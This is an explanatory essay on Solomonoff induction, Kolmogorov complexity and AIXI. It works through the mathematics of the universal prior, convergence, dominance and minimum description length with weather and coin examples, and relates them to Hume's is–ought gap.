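# Solomonoff Induction, Compression and the Is–Ought Gap in AIXI

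## What are Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the is–ought gap?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions of the next piece of data. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1960 and, more fully, in 1964. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent that predicts in this way and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Both are incomputable, which means no program can carry them out exactly, so researchers use them as standards for methods that a real computer can run.

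The is–ought gap, an idea from moral philosophy, is David Hume's 1740 observation that premises about what is are not enough to support a conclusion about what ought to be. It applies to Solomonoff induction and AIXI because their advocates use the mathematics of prediction to draw conclusions about how one should reason, and sometimes about how an agent should act.

### Predicting a sequence

Deductive reasoning draws conclusions that follow from its premises. Inductive reasoning uses observations to draw conclusions about what has not yet been observed, so it can go wrong even when the reasoner makes no mistake. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any inductive problem can be framed as predicting how a sequence continues. For example, if each wet day is recorded as 1 and each dry day as 0, a forecast for tomorrow is a probability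 for the next symbol.

A forecast has to be a probability because different rules can fit the same data. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue from a website of mathematical explanations, starts with the sequence 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29. From the third number on, each is the sum of the two before it, which suggests that 47 comes next. But a more complicated rule could produce the same seven numbers and a different eighth, so a careful predictor gives 47 a high probability and leaves a little for everything else. Predicting one symbol at a time loses no information, because multiplying the probabilities of each symbol given the earlier ones gives the probability of the whole sequence. For example, if rain tomorrow has probability 0.8, and rain the day after has probability 0.9 given rain tomorrow, then the probability of rain on both days is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

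The sequence does not have to be tidy either. Arbital's dialogue imagines a robot whose camera delivers 1920 by 1080 pixels, in 32-bit colour, sixty times a second. The camera produces one long string of zeros and ones, at about 4 gigabits per second. Anyone who can predict that string can predict what the robot will see at sunrise.

### Programs as hypotheses

A program that prints the data so far and then keeps printing has, in effect, made a prediction. Gács and Vitányi (2011) recount in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* that John McCarthy raised this idea with Solomonoff at the 1956 Dartmouth conference. McCarthy suggested that if a machine printed the beginning of a sequence and carried on, its continuation would look like a reasonable extrapolation. The participants took the idea no further. One difficulty is that infinitely many programs print any given beginning, and their continuations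 differ. For example, if ones and zeros represent wet and dry days, two programs can both print last year's record, after which one prints ones forever and the other prints zeros forever.

Comparing programs requires a common computer to run them on. A universal machine is a computer that can simulate any other computer. For each machine T, there is a fixed string of bits, called an interpreter, that can be placed in front of any program written for T so that the universal machine prints what T would have printed. An ordinary laptop is universal if we ignore its memory limits. There are many universal machines, and anyone using Solomonoff induction must choose one in advance.

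The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, measures how simple the object is by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the universal machine. A very short program can print the thousand-bit string that repeats "01" five hundred times. A record of a thousand fair coin tosses is just as long, but the shortest program that prints it is probably not much shorter than one that contains the whole record. This is because there are 2^1000 strings of a thousand bits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be shortened by more than ten bits. A string that looks irregular may still be compressible. The first million digits of π, for example, have no visible pattern, but a short program generates them all.

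Finding a short program that outputs some data is a form of compression, because anyone can recover the data by running the program. Kepler's laws did something close to this for Tycho Brahe's long tables of planetary positions. The same laws also gave positions for years Tycho never observed. A theory of prediction involves compression because a short description of past data can also predict new data.

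K depends on the choice of universal machine, but only to a limited extent. Zvonkin and Levin, in *The Complexity of Finite Objects and the Development of the Concepts of Information and Randomness*, credit Kolmogorov and Solomonoff with the theorem that switching from one universal machine to another changes K by at most a constant, which is essentially the length of an interpreter and is the same for every string. The constant hardly matters for a very long string but can dominate K for a short one. K is also incomputable. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer and record the shortest that has printed the string, which gives an upper estimate that can only fall. But a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will ever print the string, so one can't always be sure that the estimate has reached the true value.

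### Bayes' rule and the missing prior

Solomonoff's method of choosing among programs uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, called its prior. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Each rescaled result is a posterior, the hypothesis's probability after the evidence.

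Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the weather. "Wet spell" gives each day a 90 per cent chance of rain, and "mixed weather" gives each day a 50 per cent chance. Both have the same prior probability, and then it rains three days in a row. "Wet spell" gave those three days a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, and "mixed weather" gave them 0.125. The posterior probability of "wet spell" is now about 85 per cent, and the combined forecast for a fourth wet day is about 84 per cent. If "wet spell" had instead started with a prior of one in a hundred, the same three days would raise it to less than 6 per cent, and the forecast for the fourth day would be about 52 per cent. Both calculations follow Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors, which the rule does not determine.

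Solomonoff set the prior weights by program length. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2^(-n), so each additional bit halves the weight, and a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight. Rathmanner and Hutter find two old maxims in this scheme. It keeps every theory that agrees with the observations, as Epicurus advised, and favours the simpler ones, as William of Ockham advised. A string's universal prior, written M, is the sum of the weights of the shortest inputs that make the universal machine print something beginning with that string. Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that M can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, though M itself is incomputable.

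### From Solomonoff to AIXI

Solomonoff had studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. His 1960 report went to US Air Force contractors, and he followed it in 1964 with an exploratory two-part paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference*. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he describes the 1964 paper's four models of induction, offers heuristic arguments that three of them are equivalent, and concedes that there are "few rigorous results". The basic weighting was also flawed in its early form, because giving every n-bit string a weight of 2^(-n) makes the weights for each length add up to one, so the sum over all lengths is infinite.

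The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reached the same measure of complexity independently in 1963 and 1964, through an interest in information and randomness. He acknowledged Solomonoff's work once he knew of it, but the measure kept Kolmogorov's name. Leonid Levin made the universal prior rigorous in the 1970 survey with Alexander Zvonkin and in a 1971 dissertation. In the form that Gács and Vitányi give, based on Levin's definition, the universal machine is fed an endless run of coin tosses, and M is the probability that its output begins with a given string, which avoids the infinite sum. Levin also proved that, for any rival in a very wide class, M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives it. In *1971 dissertation of Leonid A. Levin*, he recalls that the dissertation circulated in a small number of copies and that only an extended abstract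 appeared in print. Solomonoff built on Levin's result in 1978 to prove that the predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data.

Hutter turned the predictor into an agent, AIXI, in 2000 and developed the theory in a 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could be producing its percepts in response to its actions, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

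### Hume's observation

The passage on "is" and "ought" closes David Hume's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Earlier in the section, Hume argues that reasoning alone cannot tell virtue from vice. He gives the example of a wilful murder. Someone who examines it from every side will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice, until they look within themselves and find a feeling of disapproval.

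Hume then says that other moralists start with statements about what is or is not the case, concerning God or human affairs, and suddenly switch to statements that all contain an "ought" or an "ought not". The change is easy to miss, but he thinks it matters because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation". A writer who introduces it should therefore explain it and give a reason for thinking that it can follow from statements of an entirely different kind.

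Scholars dispute how much Hume meant by this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains. The dominant twentieth-century reading was that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises, a logical thesis that the philosopher R. M. Hare called "Hume's Law". Some scholars take Hume to deny only that strict demonstration can establish a moral conclusion, which leaves open whether a good probabilistic argument might. Others think he meant that people need feeling to first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice. On this view, someone who already has those ideas may infer moral conclusions from facts about what observers approve of. These narrower readings are relevant to Solomonoff induction, which deals in probabilities throughout. On all of these readings, though, Hume still asks anyone who moves from "is" to "ought" to justify the move.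 If the justification is a premise about values or rationality that the observations do not supply, it is a normative assumption.

### Rain, forecasts and umbrellas

"Ought" applies to beliefs as well as conduct, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain tomorrow. "It will rain" is a descriptive claim, a claim about what is, was or will be the case, and it can be checked against tomorrow's weather. "One ought to trust this forecast" is an epistemic norm, a claim about how one ought to form beliefs or predictions. "One ought to take an umbrella" is a practical norm, a claim about what one ought to do or want. Moral claims are also practical norms.

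Any of these can hold without the others. It may rain as a tea-leaf reader predicted, even though nobody ought to have trusted the prediction. A good forecaster may deserve trust even on a day when the predicted rain doesn't come. A walker who fully believes the forecast but enjoys getting wet has no evident reason to carry an umbrella. That the forecaster has been right nine times in ten is another descriptive claim. It supports trusting the forecast if one ought to rely on methods with good records, and it supports taking the umbrella only if staying dry is also worth the effort.

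Writers on Solomonoff induction often describe it in terms of what we should believe. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the study of induction aims to show how we should keep our beliefs rational under uncertainty, and Arbital's dialogue presents the theory as an ideal answer to the question "What should our priors be?" Solomonoff, however, wrote in the abstract of a 1997 paper that the only argument worth considering for his methods is whether they give good probabilities for future events, and that agreement with our intuitions about induction is a side issue. Whether the methods give good probabilities is a descriptive question, and mathematics can help a great deal in answering it. If they do, anyone who already wants good probabilities has a reason to use them.

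Practical norms raise a further difficulty because, in Hume's view, reason can correct our factual beliefs but cannot judge the ends those beliefs serve, such as wanting a pleasant taste. In his example, a man sees a fruit at a distance, wrongly believes it will taste good, and then picks a way of reaching it that will not work. Hume finds only two errors here, one about the fruit and one about the means. Both are errors of fact, and a good enough predictor would have prevented them by telling the man how the fruit would taste and which path led to the tree.

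Solomonoff induction is the theoretical limit of the predictor described here, and AIXI uses that predictor to pursue a reward. The question is how much the best possible compression of experience can establish about what will happen, what anyone ought to believe, and what anyone ought to want or do.

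## How does compressing the past give a prediction?

Solomonoff's predictor gives every possible string a weight. If x is the record so far, the predicted probability of rain tomorrow is the weight of "x, then rain" divided by the weight of x. Short programs contribute most of a string's weight, so the forecast favours continuations that keep the description of the whole record short.

### Weighing the programs

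The definition uses a type of universal machine called a monotone machine. It reads its input one bit at a time and writes its output one symbol at a time, and a program may go on printing forever. The machine can't erase anything it has written, so more input can only add to the output.

A program p is minimal for a string x if the output begins with x once the machine has read all of p, and no shorter beginning of p is enough. If |p| is the length of p in bits, the universal prior is

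M(x) = the sum of 2^(-|p|) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Without the word "minimal", the sum would also count every longer input that starts with one of these programs and would be infinite, as it was in Solomonoff's early version.

These longer inputs also explain why each extra bit halves a program's weight. Rathmanner and Hutter start with all inputs of some fixed length and give each the same weight. Of the 4,096 inputs of 12 bits, 64 begin with a given 6-bit program but only one is a given 12-bit program, so the shorter program gets 64 times the weight.

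### From weights to a forecast

The probability that the next symbol is b, given the record x, is

M(b|x) = M(xb) / M(x),

where xb is the string x followed by b. This is the ordinary rule for conditional probability.

Suppose the record is 010101 and only two programs print it. Program A is "repeat 01", takes 6 bits, and predicts 0. Program B is "print 010101, then only 1s", takes 12 bits, and predicts 1. (These lengths are invented, and the real ones would depend on the universal machine.) Then

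M(010101) = 2^(-6) + 2^(-12) = 65/4096

M(0101010) = 2^(-6) = 64/4096

M(0|010101) = 64/65, or about 98.5 per cent.

If the next symbol is 0, program B no longer fits the record, so all further forecasts come from A. If it is 1, A no longer fits and they come from B. With priors of 2^(-6) for A and 2^(-12) for B, Bayes' rule also gives A a posterior probability of 64/65.

The real sum runs over infinitely many programs. Some are longer ways of writing "repeat 01", and others follow the pattern for a while and then break it. For example, a program that prints n ones and then a zero must encode n, which takes about K(n) bits. Rathmanner and Hutter report that, after n ones, M gives a zero a probability of 2^(-K(n)), up to a constant factor. The number 1,000,000 has a shorter description than 982,093, so M gives a break a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both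 probabilities are very small.

### Why some probability is lost

Some programs print x and then nothing more, either because they halt or because they compute forever without writing another symbol. They add to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1). Suppose a program C, 10 bits long, prints 010101 and stops. Its weight is 4/4096, which raises M(010101) to 69/4096. The forecast is now 64/69 for 0 and 1/69 for 1, and the remaining 4/69, nearly 6 per cent, goes to neither. Because its probabilities can add up to less than one, M is a semimeasure:

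M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x).

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that M loses some probability after every string. Any program whose output begins with x can be made to stop right after printing x by putting a short instruction in front of it. The instruction has to contain the length of x, which takes K(length of x) bits, so the lost share of M(x) is at least a constant times 2^(-K(length of x)).

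We can't leave these programs out of the sum because there is no general way to identify them, for the same reason that K is incomputable. A program that is printing nothing may just be slow. Solomonoff instead rescaled the forecasts after each string so that they add up to one, which in the example brings the probability of 0 back to 64/65. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, point out that the rescaled version gives every string at least as much probability as M does, so it predicts just as well. But according to Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, the rescaled version can't be approximated from below, unlike M. Most of the theory therefore uses M without rescaling.

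Some writers interpret the lost probability as the chance that the data will end. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg disagrees in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). Sterkenburg argues that if any inductive problem can be written as a string, the string can also include the end of the data, and regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity.

### Good prediction is short coding

Log loss scores a forecast by the probability P it gave to the actual outcome. The penalty is -log2 P bits, so it is 1 bit when P is 1/2, 3 bits when P is 1/8, and zero when the forecast was certain of the right outcome.

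Suppose a forecaster gave the actual weather on three successive days probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The losses are 1, 2 and 1 bits, or 4 bits in total. The probability of the whole three-day record is the product of the three, or 1/16, and -log2(1/16) is also 4. This always works, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For Solomonoff's predictor, then,

total log loss on x = -log2 M(x).

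The right-hand side is also the code length of x, the number of bits that an ideal code based on M would use for it. Arithmetic coding is a method for turning predictions into a code. The sender and receiver run the same predictor and start with the interval from 0 to 1. For each symbol, the sender narrows the interval to a part whose share of the current width equals the probability the predictor gave that symbol. After the whole string x, the width of the interval is the probability of x. The sender then transmits a binary fraction that identifies the interval, using at most two bits more than -log2 of its width. The receiver can retrace the divisions and recover every symbol, including any to which the predictor gave a low probability.

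A code can also provide forecasts. If no code word is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(-length) for all code words sum to at most one, so they can serve as probabilities. Suppose a compression program needs 100 bits to store a weather record followed by a wet day and 103 bits to store the same record followed by a dry day. The three-bit difference implies odds of 2^3, or eight, to one in favour of rain. Reducing total log loss is therefore the same task as shortening a lossless code.

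In the example with programs A and B, the code length of 010101 is -log2(65/4096), or about 5.98 bits. The string has only six symbols, so compression saves almost nothing. If the alternation continues for a thousand symbols, program A still prints the whole string, so M never falls below 2^(-6) and the total loss never exceeds 6 bits. The first six symbols account for 5.98 of those bits, which leaves at most about 0.02 bits of loss for the other 994. When a short program prints both the past and the future, the future takes few additional bits to encode, which means that M gives it a high probability.

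### All the programs, or only the shortest?

M(x) depends on more than the length of the shortest program. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that a string's prior is higher if its programs are shorter, and also if it has more of them. For example, sixty-four 12-bit programs together weigh as much as one 6-bit program. A simpler method would use only the shortest program that prints the record and trust its continuation, which in the earlier example would mean predicting 0 with certainty.

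*Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) studies a predictor that replaces the sum with its largest term, the weight of the shortest program. For whole strings, this weight is extremely close to M. But a forecast is a ratio of two weights, and small errors in the weights can produce a large error in the ratio. Program lengths are whole numbers, so the ratio must be a power of one half, such as 1, 1/2 or 1/4. If each day has an independent 70 per cent chance of rain, this predictor's forecasts can never settle near 0.7, whereas M's forecasts do.

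Hutter found that the shortest-program forecasts converge when a program generates the data without randomness, though the probabilities they give to wrong symbols can shrink slowly. With noisy data, the forecasts can fail to converge at all. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows, however, that under certain conditions, and for long enough typical data, choosing the continuation that adds least to the length of the shortest program predicts well. The best forecast may still require the weighted sum of all the programs.

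### M as a mixture of hypotheses

Although programs for the universal machine are deterministic, M includes hypotheses such as "each day has a 75 per cent chance of rain" by using part of the input as a source of chance. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish inputs that specify a single deterministic computation from "samplers", which contain the code for a random process and then treat the rest of the input as coin tosses.

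For example, a sampler could read two bits for each day and print 0 for a dry day if both bits are 0, or 1 for a wet day otherwise. Three days use six bits, and 27 of the 64 six-bit strings produce three wet days. The fraction 27/64 equals 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4, the probability of three wet days under the hypothesis. Each of the 27 strings, placed after the sampler's code, is a separate program in the sum for M(111). Together, these programs contribute the weight of the code multiplied by 27/64.

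Wood and colleagues group the whole sum in this way. Every input that makes the universal machine print anything consists of an interpreter for some machine, number i in a list of all monotone machines, and then a program for that machine. Let w(i) be 2^(-length of the interpreter), and let P_i(x) be the probability that machine i prints something beginning with x when its input is a run of fair coin tosses. Then

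M(x) = w(1) P_1(x) + w(2) P_2(x) + w(3) P_3(x) + ...

This is a Bayesian mixture, an average of the probabilities that different hypotheses give to the data, weighted by the hypotheses' priors, w(i). The hypotheses are the lower semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can produce rising estimates that approach the true value, although we can't generally tell from the estimates how close they are. This class includes every computable probability distribution and M.

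Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, explains two problems with mixing only the computable probability distributions. No program can list all of them without also listing something else, and none of them gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each of the others gives it. Admitting machines that may stop printing solves both problems. A program can list every monotone machine, and the mixture of all their semimeasures belongs to the class that it mixes.

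The two definitions are exactly equivalent. Wood and colleagues prove that if the weights are positive, lower semicomputable and add up to at most one, any mixture of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures equals M for some universal machine, on every string except the empty one. Choosing a universal machine is therefore the same as choosing a set of prior weights. Sterkenburg shows that the coin that generates the input need not be fair. If it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the possible universal machines still yield the same set of priors, subject to a technical condition on the machines. But with a biased coin, the weight of an input no longer depends only on its length. This weakens the argument that M's success comes from a preference for short programs, since one can define the same M without giving each program a weight of 2^(-length).

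### Dominance

The mixture form leads directly to a guarantee about M's losses. For any string x and any rival predictor i in the class:

1. M(x) ≥ w(i) P_i(x), because M(x) is the sum of this term and others that are never negative.
2. -log2 M(x) ≤ -log2 P_i(x) - log2 w(i), from taking logarithms and changing the signs.
3. M's total log loss minus the rival's total log loss is therefore at most -log2 w(i).

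The first line is Levin's dominance result about M and its rivals, with w(i) as the fixed fraction. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives this fraction as 2^(-K), where K is the length of the shortest program for the rival.

If a rival's initial weight is 1/1024, M's total loss can exceed the rival's by at most 10 bits. This limit does not grow with the number of symbols, so after ten million symbols it amounts to a millionth of a bit per symbol. The derivation assumes nothing about where the data come from, so the limit holds for every string, including one that an adversary picks to make M predict badly. However, the limit only compares M with its rivals, so if they all predict a string badly, M may too.

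Troiani and Murfet apply dominance to statistical models with adjustable parameters. They consider a statistician who starts with a prior over the parameters and updates it by Bayes' rule as the data arrive. For any computable model that meets certain conditions, such as giving no outcome a probability too close to zero, they construct one machine whose probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the statistician's. M's total loss therefore exceeds the statistician's by at most the length of the machine's code plus about 2.4 bits, however much data arrives.

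### How quickly the forecasts converge

Dominance compares M with its rivals. Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978 compares M's forecasts with the true probabilities, so it has to assume that there are some. Suppose that a computable probability distribution μ generates the data, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes μ. At each step, take the difference between M's probability and the true probability for each possible next symbol, square the differences and add them up. In the form that Hutter gives,

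expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2, up to an additive constant,

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The total covers every step of an infinite sequence, so the errors must eventually shrink towards zero, except on sequences that together have probability zero. Legg states the theorem with half this bound because he counts the error for only one of the two symbols.

The proof combines the coding identity with dominance. At each step, M's squared error is at most its expected extra log loss compared with predicting with μ, measured in natural logarithms. For example, if the true chance of rain is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.7, the squared errors for rain and no rain add up to 0.08, and the expected extra loss is about 0.087. By the coding identity, the extra losses from all the steps add up to the difference between two code lengths. Dominance limits that difference to about K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln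 2 in natural logarithms.

Suppose a 100-bit program computes the true probabilities of rain. Ignoring the additive constant, the expected total squared error is at most 69.3. Each day on which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such days is at most about 6,930, however long the record. That is less than 0.7 per cent of a million days. With a 1,000-bit program, the limit would be ten times higher. The theorem does not limit when the bad forecasts occur, so they need not all come early.

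If the source has no randomness, a similar bound applies to how far the probability M gives the correct next symbol falls below 1. In the example of program A, where the true sequence is 010101 repeated forever, these shortfalls add up to at most 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2, over the whole infinite sequence.

The theorem requires μ to be computable and assumes that the forecasts don't affect the data. Legg's examples of data that meet the second condition are the movements of the planets and a stock market in which the forecaster has too little money to move prices. The days don't have to be independent, the climate doesn't have to be stable, and the predictor doesn't need to be given μ. If no computable distribution generates the data, the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, but the limit on extra log loss still holds.

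When K(μ) is large, the bound looks weak even for data that soon become easy to predict. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of one complicated picture repeated forever. If the shortest program for the picture is about a million bits long, the theorem limits the total error only to about 693,000. They therefore cite a bound on future errors that replaces K(μ) with the length of the shortest program that computes μ given the past data, plus a small term for the amount of data seen so far. Once the full picture has appeared, that program only has to copy it, so the bound on the total remaining error is very small.

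## Does lossless compression make the predictor fit noise?

Every program that contributes to M(x) reproduces x exactly. If x is a video of a sunrise, the program has to reproduce the random flicker of each pixel as well as the sunrise. Scientists don't expect a theory to match the data this exactly. Newton's law of falling bodies ignores air resistance and the experimenter's reaction time, so it rarely matches a table of measured times exactly, yet it predicts new measurements well. One objection to Solomonoff induction is that it rejects good approximate theories and keeps complicated ones that happen to fit the noise.

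Statisticians call this fault overfitting. Grünwald illustrates it with curves in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. A polynomial of degree n - 1 can pass through all n points on a graph, but it usually lies far from a second set of points from the same source. A simpler curve that narrowly misses most of the first set fits the second set better. Image files raise a similar worry. PNG is lossless, so a PNG file of a photograph has to store all the noise. A JPEG file discards fine detail and is much smaller, though it looks almost the same. If a good predictor should also discard detail, lossless compression is the wrong ideal.

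### A rule plus the noise

The reply is that a program can contain an approximate theory and, separately, the corrections that turn the theory's output into the exact record. This is a two-part code. If H is the hypothesis and D is the data, its length is

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number that describe the data once the hypothesis is known. For a hypothesis that gives probabilities, an ideal code makes the second part -log2 P(D|H) bits long.

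Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and 1,000 tosses give 900 heads and 100 tails. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails takes 1,000 bits. Under the rule "heads with probability 0.9", each head takes -log2 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, and each tail takes about 3.32 bits. The whole record then takes

900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32 = about 469 bits.

If the rule takes 30 bits (an invented figure), the total is 499 bits, about half the length of the literal record. The code is still lossless, since the 469 bits specify exactly which tosses were tails. Few records of this kind have a much shorter description, so a more complicated program usually can't save space by encoding a pattern in the tails.

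### Why the next forecast is still about 0.9

A sampler for this coin can run arithmetic coding in reverse. It reads the input that follows the rule as a binary fraction between 0 and 1. At each toss, the lower nine-tenths of the current interval stands for heads. The fractions that produce our record fill an interval of width 0.9^900 × 0.1^100, or about 2^(-469). Nine-tenths of this interval leads to heads on toss 1,001, so together these programs give heads a probability of 0.9.

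The 469 bits therefore reproduce the past noise without changing the forecast, whereas the overfitted polynomial's coefficients both reproduce the noise and determine its forecast.

Programs that fit the record and then break the pattern hardly change the forecast. A program that uses the 0.9 rule for 1,000 tosses and then switches to predicting tails might be 15 bits longer than the 0.9 rule alone. It would then have 1/32,768 of that rule's weight and would lower the forecast for heads by less than 0.00003.

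Reproducing the same record with a bias of 0.8 takes about 522 bits, so a rule with that bias and the same length as the 0.9 rule has only about 2^(-53) of its weight. A bias of 0.91 takes less than one bit more than 0.9, so that rule keeps a substantial weight. The mixture's forecast is therefore an average over biases close to 0.9.

### When is a more accurate theory worth its extra length?

The same calculation applies to approximate theories of measured quantities. Suppose theory A is 100 bits longer than theory B, but B's errors are typically 5 per cent larger. At a fixed, fine precision, recording one of B's errors takes log2(1.05), or about 0.07, more bits than recording one of A's. The two total code lengths become equal after

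100 / 0.0704 = about 1,420 samples.

After about 94 more samples, A has 100 times B's weight. A's greater accuracy saves bits on every sample, so even a small improvement eventually outweighs the one-time penalty for A's extra length.

The calculation uses the total error, which includes noise in the measuring instrument. Suppose this noise accounts for half of B's mean squared error and the errors are normally distributed. Making the theory itself 5 per cent more accurate then saves only about 0.036 bits per sample, and A catches up after about 2,800 samples. With fewer samples, M still gives more weight to the shorter, less accurate theory, which is the opposite of overfitting.

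### Patterns among data that follow no known rule

The noise in the coin example has a simple distribution, but most of what a camera records does not. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) considers the task of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule should be easy to learn, but any realistic probability distribution over films might be very complex, and it isn't clear what "realistic" would mean. The bound in the convergence theorem depends on the complexity of that whole distribution, so it gives only a weak guarantee of how quickly M learns the simple rule.

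In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied this problem without assuming any distribution. In one of their examples, every even bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11, while the odd bits can be anything. They proved that the rescaled version of M, whose forecasts add up to one, predicts the even bits with probability approaching 1. The same holds for any computable pattern that fixes infinitely many of the bits. Rescaling rarely matters elsewhere in the theory, but without it M can fail even on the repeated bits, because the share of probability it loses need not shrink to zero.

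That proof doesn't establish how fast the predictor learns. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that, at the positions the pattern fixes, the squared errors of the rescaled forecasts have a finite sum. Their upper bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. For classification tasks such as the film example, the bound grows only polynomially with the length of the classifier, provided the classifier runs within a fixed computable time limit. The sum of the unsquared errors can be infinite, though it grows slowly.

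Lattimore and colleagues also asked whether the predictor learns patterns that hold only statistically, such as even bits that copy the previous bit nine times in ten. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) shows that a variant of the predictor does. This variant uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The question is still open for ordinary Solomonoff induction.

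### What the objection gets right

Exact reproduction doesn't separate structure from noise. The length of the 499-bit program for the coin record doesn't show how many of its bits describe the rule and how many encode the noise. Kolmogorov complexity (K) measures how much information a string contains, whether or not that information is worth knowing. A record of a thousand fair tosses almost certainly has a higher K than the biased record, even though almost all of it is noise.

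The objection is also right to distinguish being close to the truth from being probably true. Suppose a length is really 10.1 metres. Theory X predicts 10 metres, with a typical error of 0.01, and theory Y predicts 11 metres, with a typical error of 1. X is much closer, but if both theories use a normal distribution for their errors, X's log loss on an accurate measurement is about 65 bits higher, because it gives an error of 0.1 almost no probability. M also includes a version of X with a typical error of 0.1, whose log loss is about 3 bits lower than Y's. A theory's distance from the truth affects its weight only through the probability it gave to the data, so a close theory can do well only if it describes its errors realistically.

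### Choosing a model

Minimum description length, or MDL, is a statistical method that uses two-part codes to choose a hypothesis. In its simplest form, it selects the H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H). A straight line fitted to Grünwald's points has a short description but leaves large errors to encode, while the polynomial through every point leaves no errors but has many coefficients. A fairly simple curve with small errors usually gives the shortest total. The method doesn't require any of the candidates to be true.

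MDL does require a code for the hypotheses, and Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. Practical versions therefore fix a limited class of models in advance. For coin tosses, a statistician can first state the number of tails and then specify which record with that number occurred. In our example, the number of tails is between 0 and 1,000, so stating it takes about 10 bits. There are about 2^464 records with exactly 100 tails, so specifying the record takes about 464 more bits, for a total of about 474. Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016) compared this type of code with a standard alternative in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* and found that the enumerative code compressed better.

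Kolmogorov proposed a more general way to separate structure from noise in the early 1970s. His models are finite sets of strings. If x belongs to a set S, one can describe x by describing S and then giving x's position in a list of its members, which takes log2|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The structure function records the shortest possible second part when the description of the set is limited to α bits:

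h_x(α) = the smallest log2|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

For the coin record, a very small α allows only a set such as "all records of 1,000 tosses", which leaves 1,000 bits for the position. A few more bits allow "all records with exactly 100 tails", which leaves 464. After that, each extra bit in the set's description typically shortens the position by only about one bit, because it copies part of the noise into the model. The minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest set for which the two parts together are as short as K(x), up to a constant. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, treat its description as the meaningful information in x and the position as noise, so simpler models underfit and more complex ones overfit.

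They also prove that, among sets within any given complexity limit, the one with the shortest two-part code fits the string as well as any other, up to small logarithmic terms. A set fits a string well if the string is a typical member, with no special features that would shorten its description. For example, suppose that every tenth toss in a record of 1,000 is tails. The set of all 1,000-toss records with 100 tails is a poor model of that record, because it misses the regular spacing that lets a short program print it. The result holds for every string and doesn't assume that the data came from a random source.

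Epstein (*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, 2024) doubts that the Kolmogorov structure function can identify good models of real data. For almost every string, some set with a very short description gives a nearly optimal two-part code. That set may be little more than a large batch of strings whose shortest programs are below a certain length, so it doesn't describe the source of the data, such as a coin or a camera. The exceptions are strings that contain substantial information about which programs halt, and Epstein relies on Levin's postulate that such strings can't be found in the physical world. If the postulate is true, separating structure from noise requires someone to choose substantial limits on both the models and the codes, as in practical MDL.

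### Deciding what to discard

The separation can work well when the limits suit the data. De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, took a 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white picture of a cross and flipped 377 pixels at random. They then searched for a simpler picture that gave the shortest two-part description of the noisy one, using an ordinary compression method in place of K. The picture they found took about 260 bits and differed from the original cross in only three pixels. A simple filter that flipped any pixel that disagreed with at least five of its eight neighbours left 40 errors.

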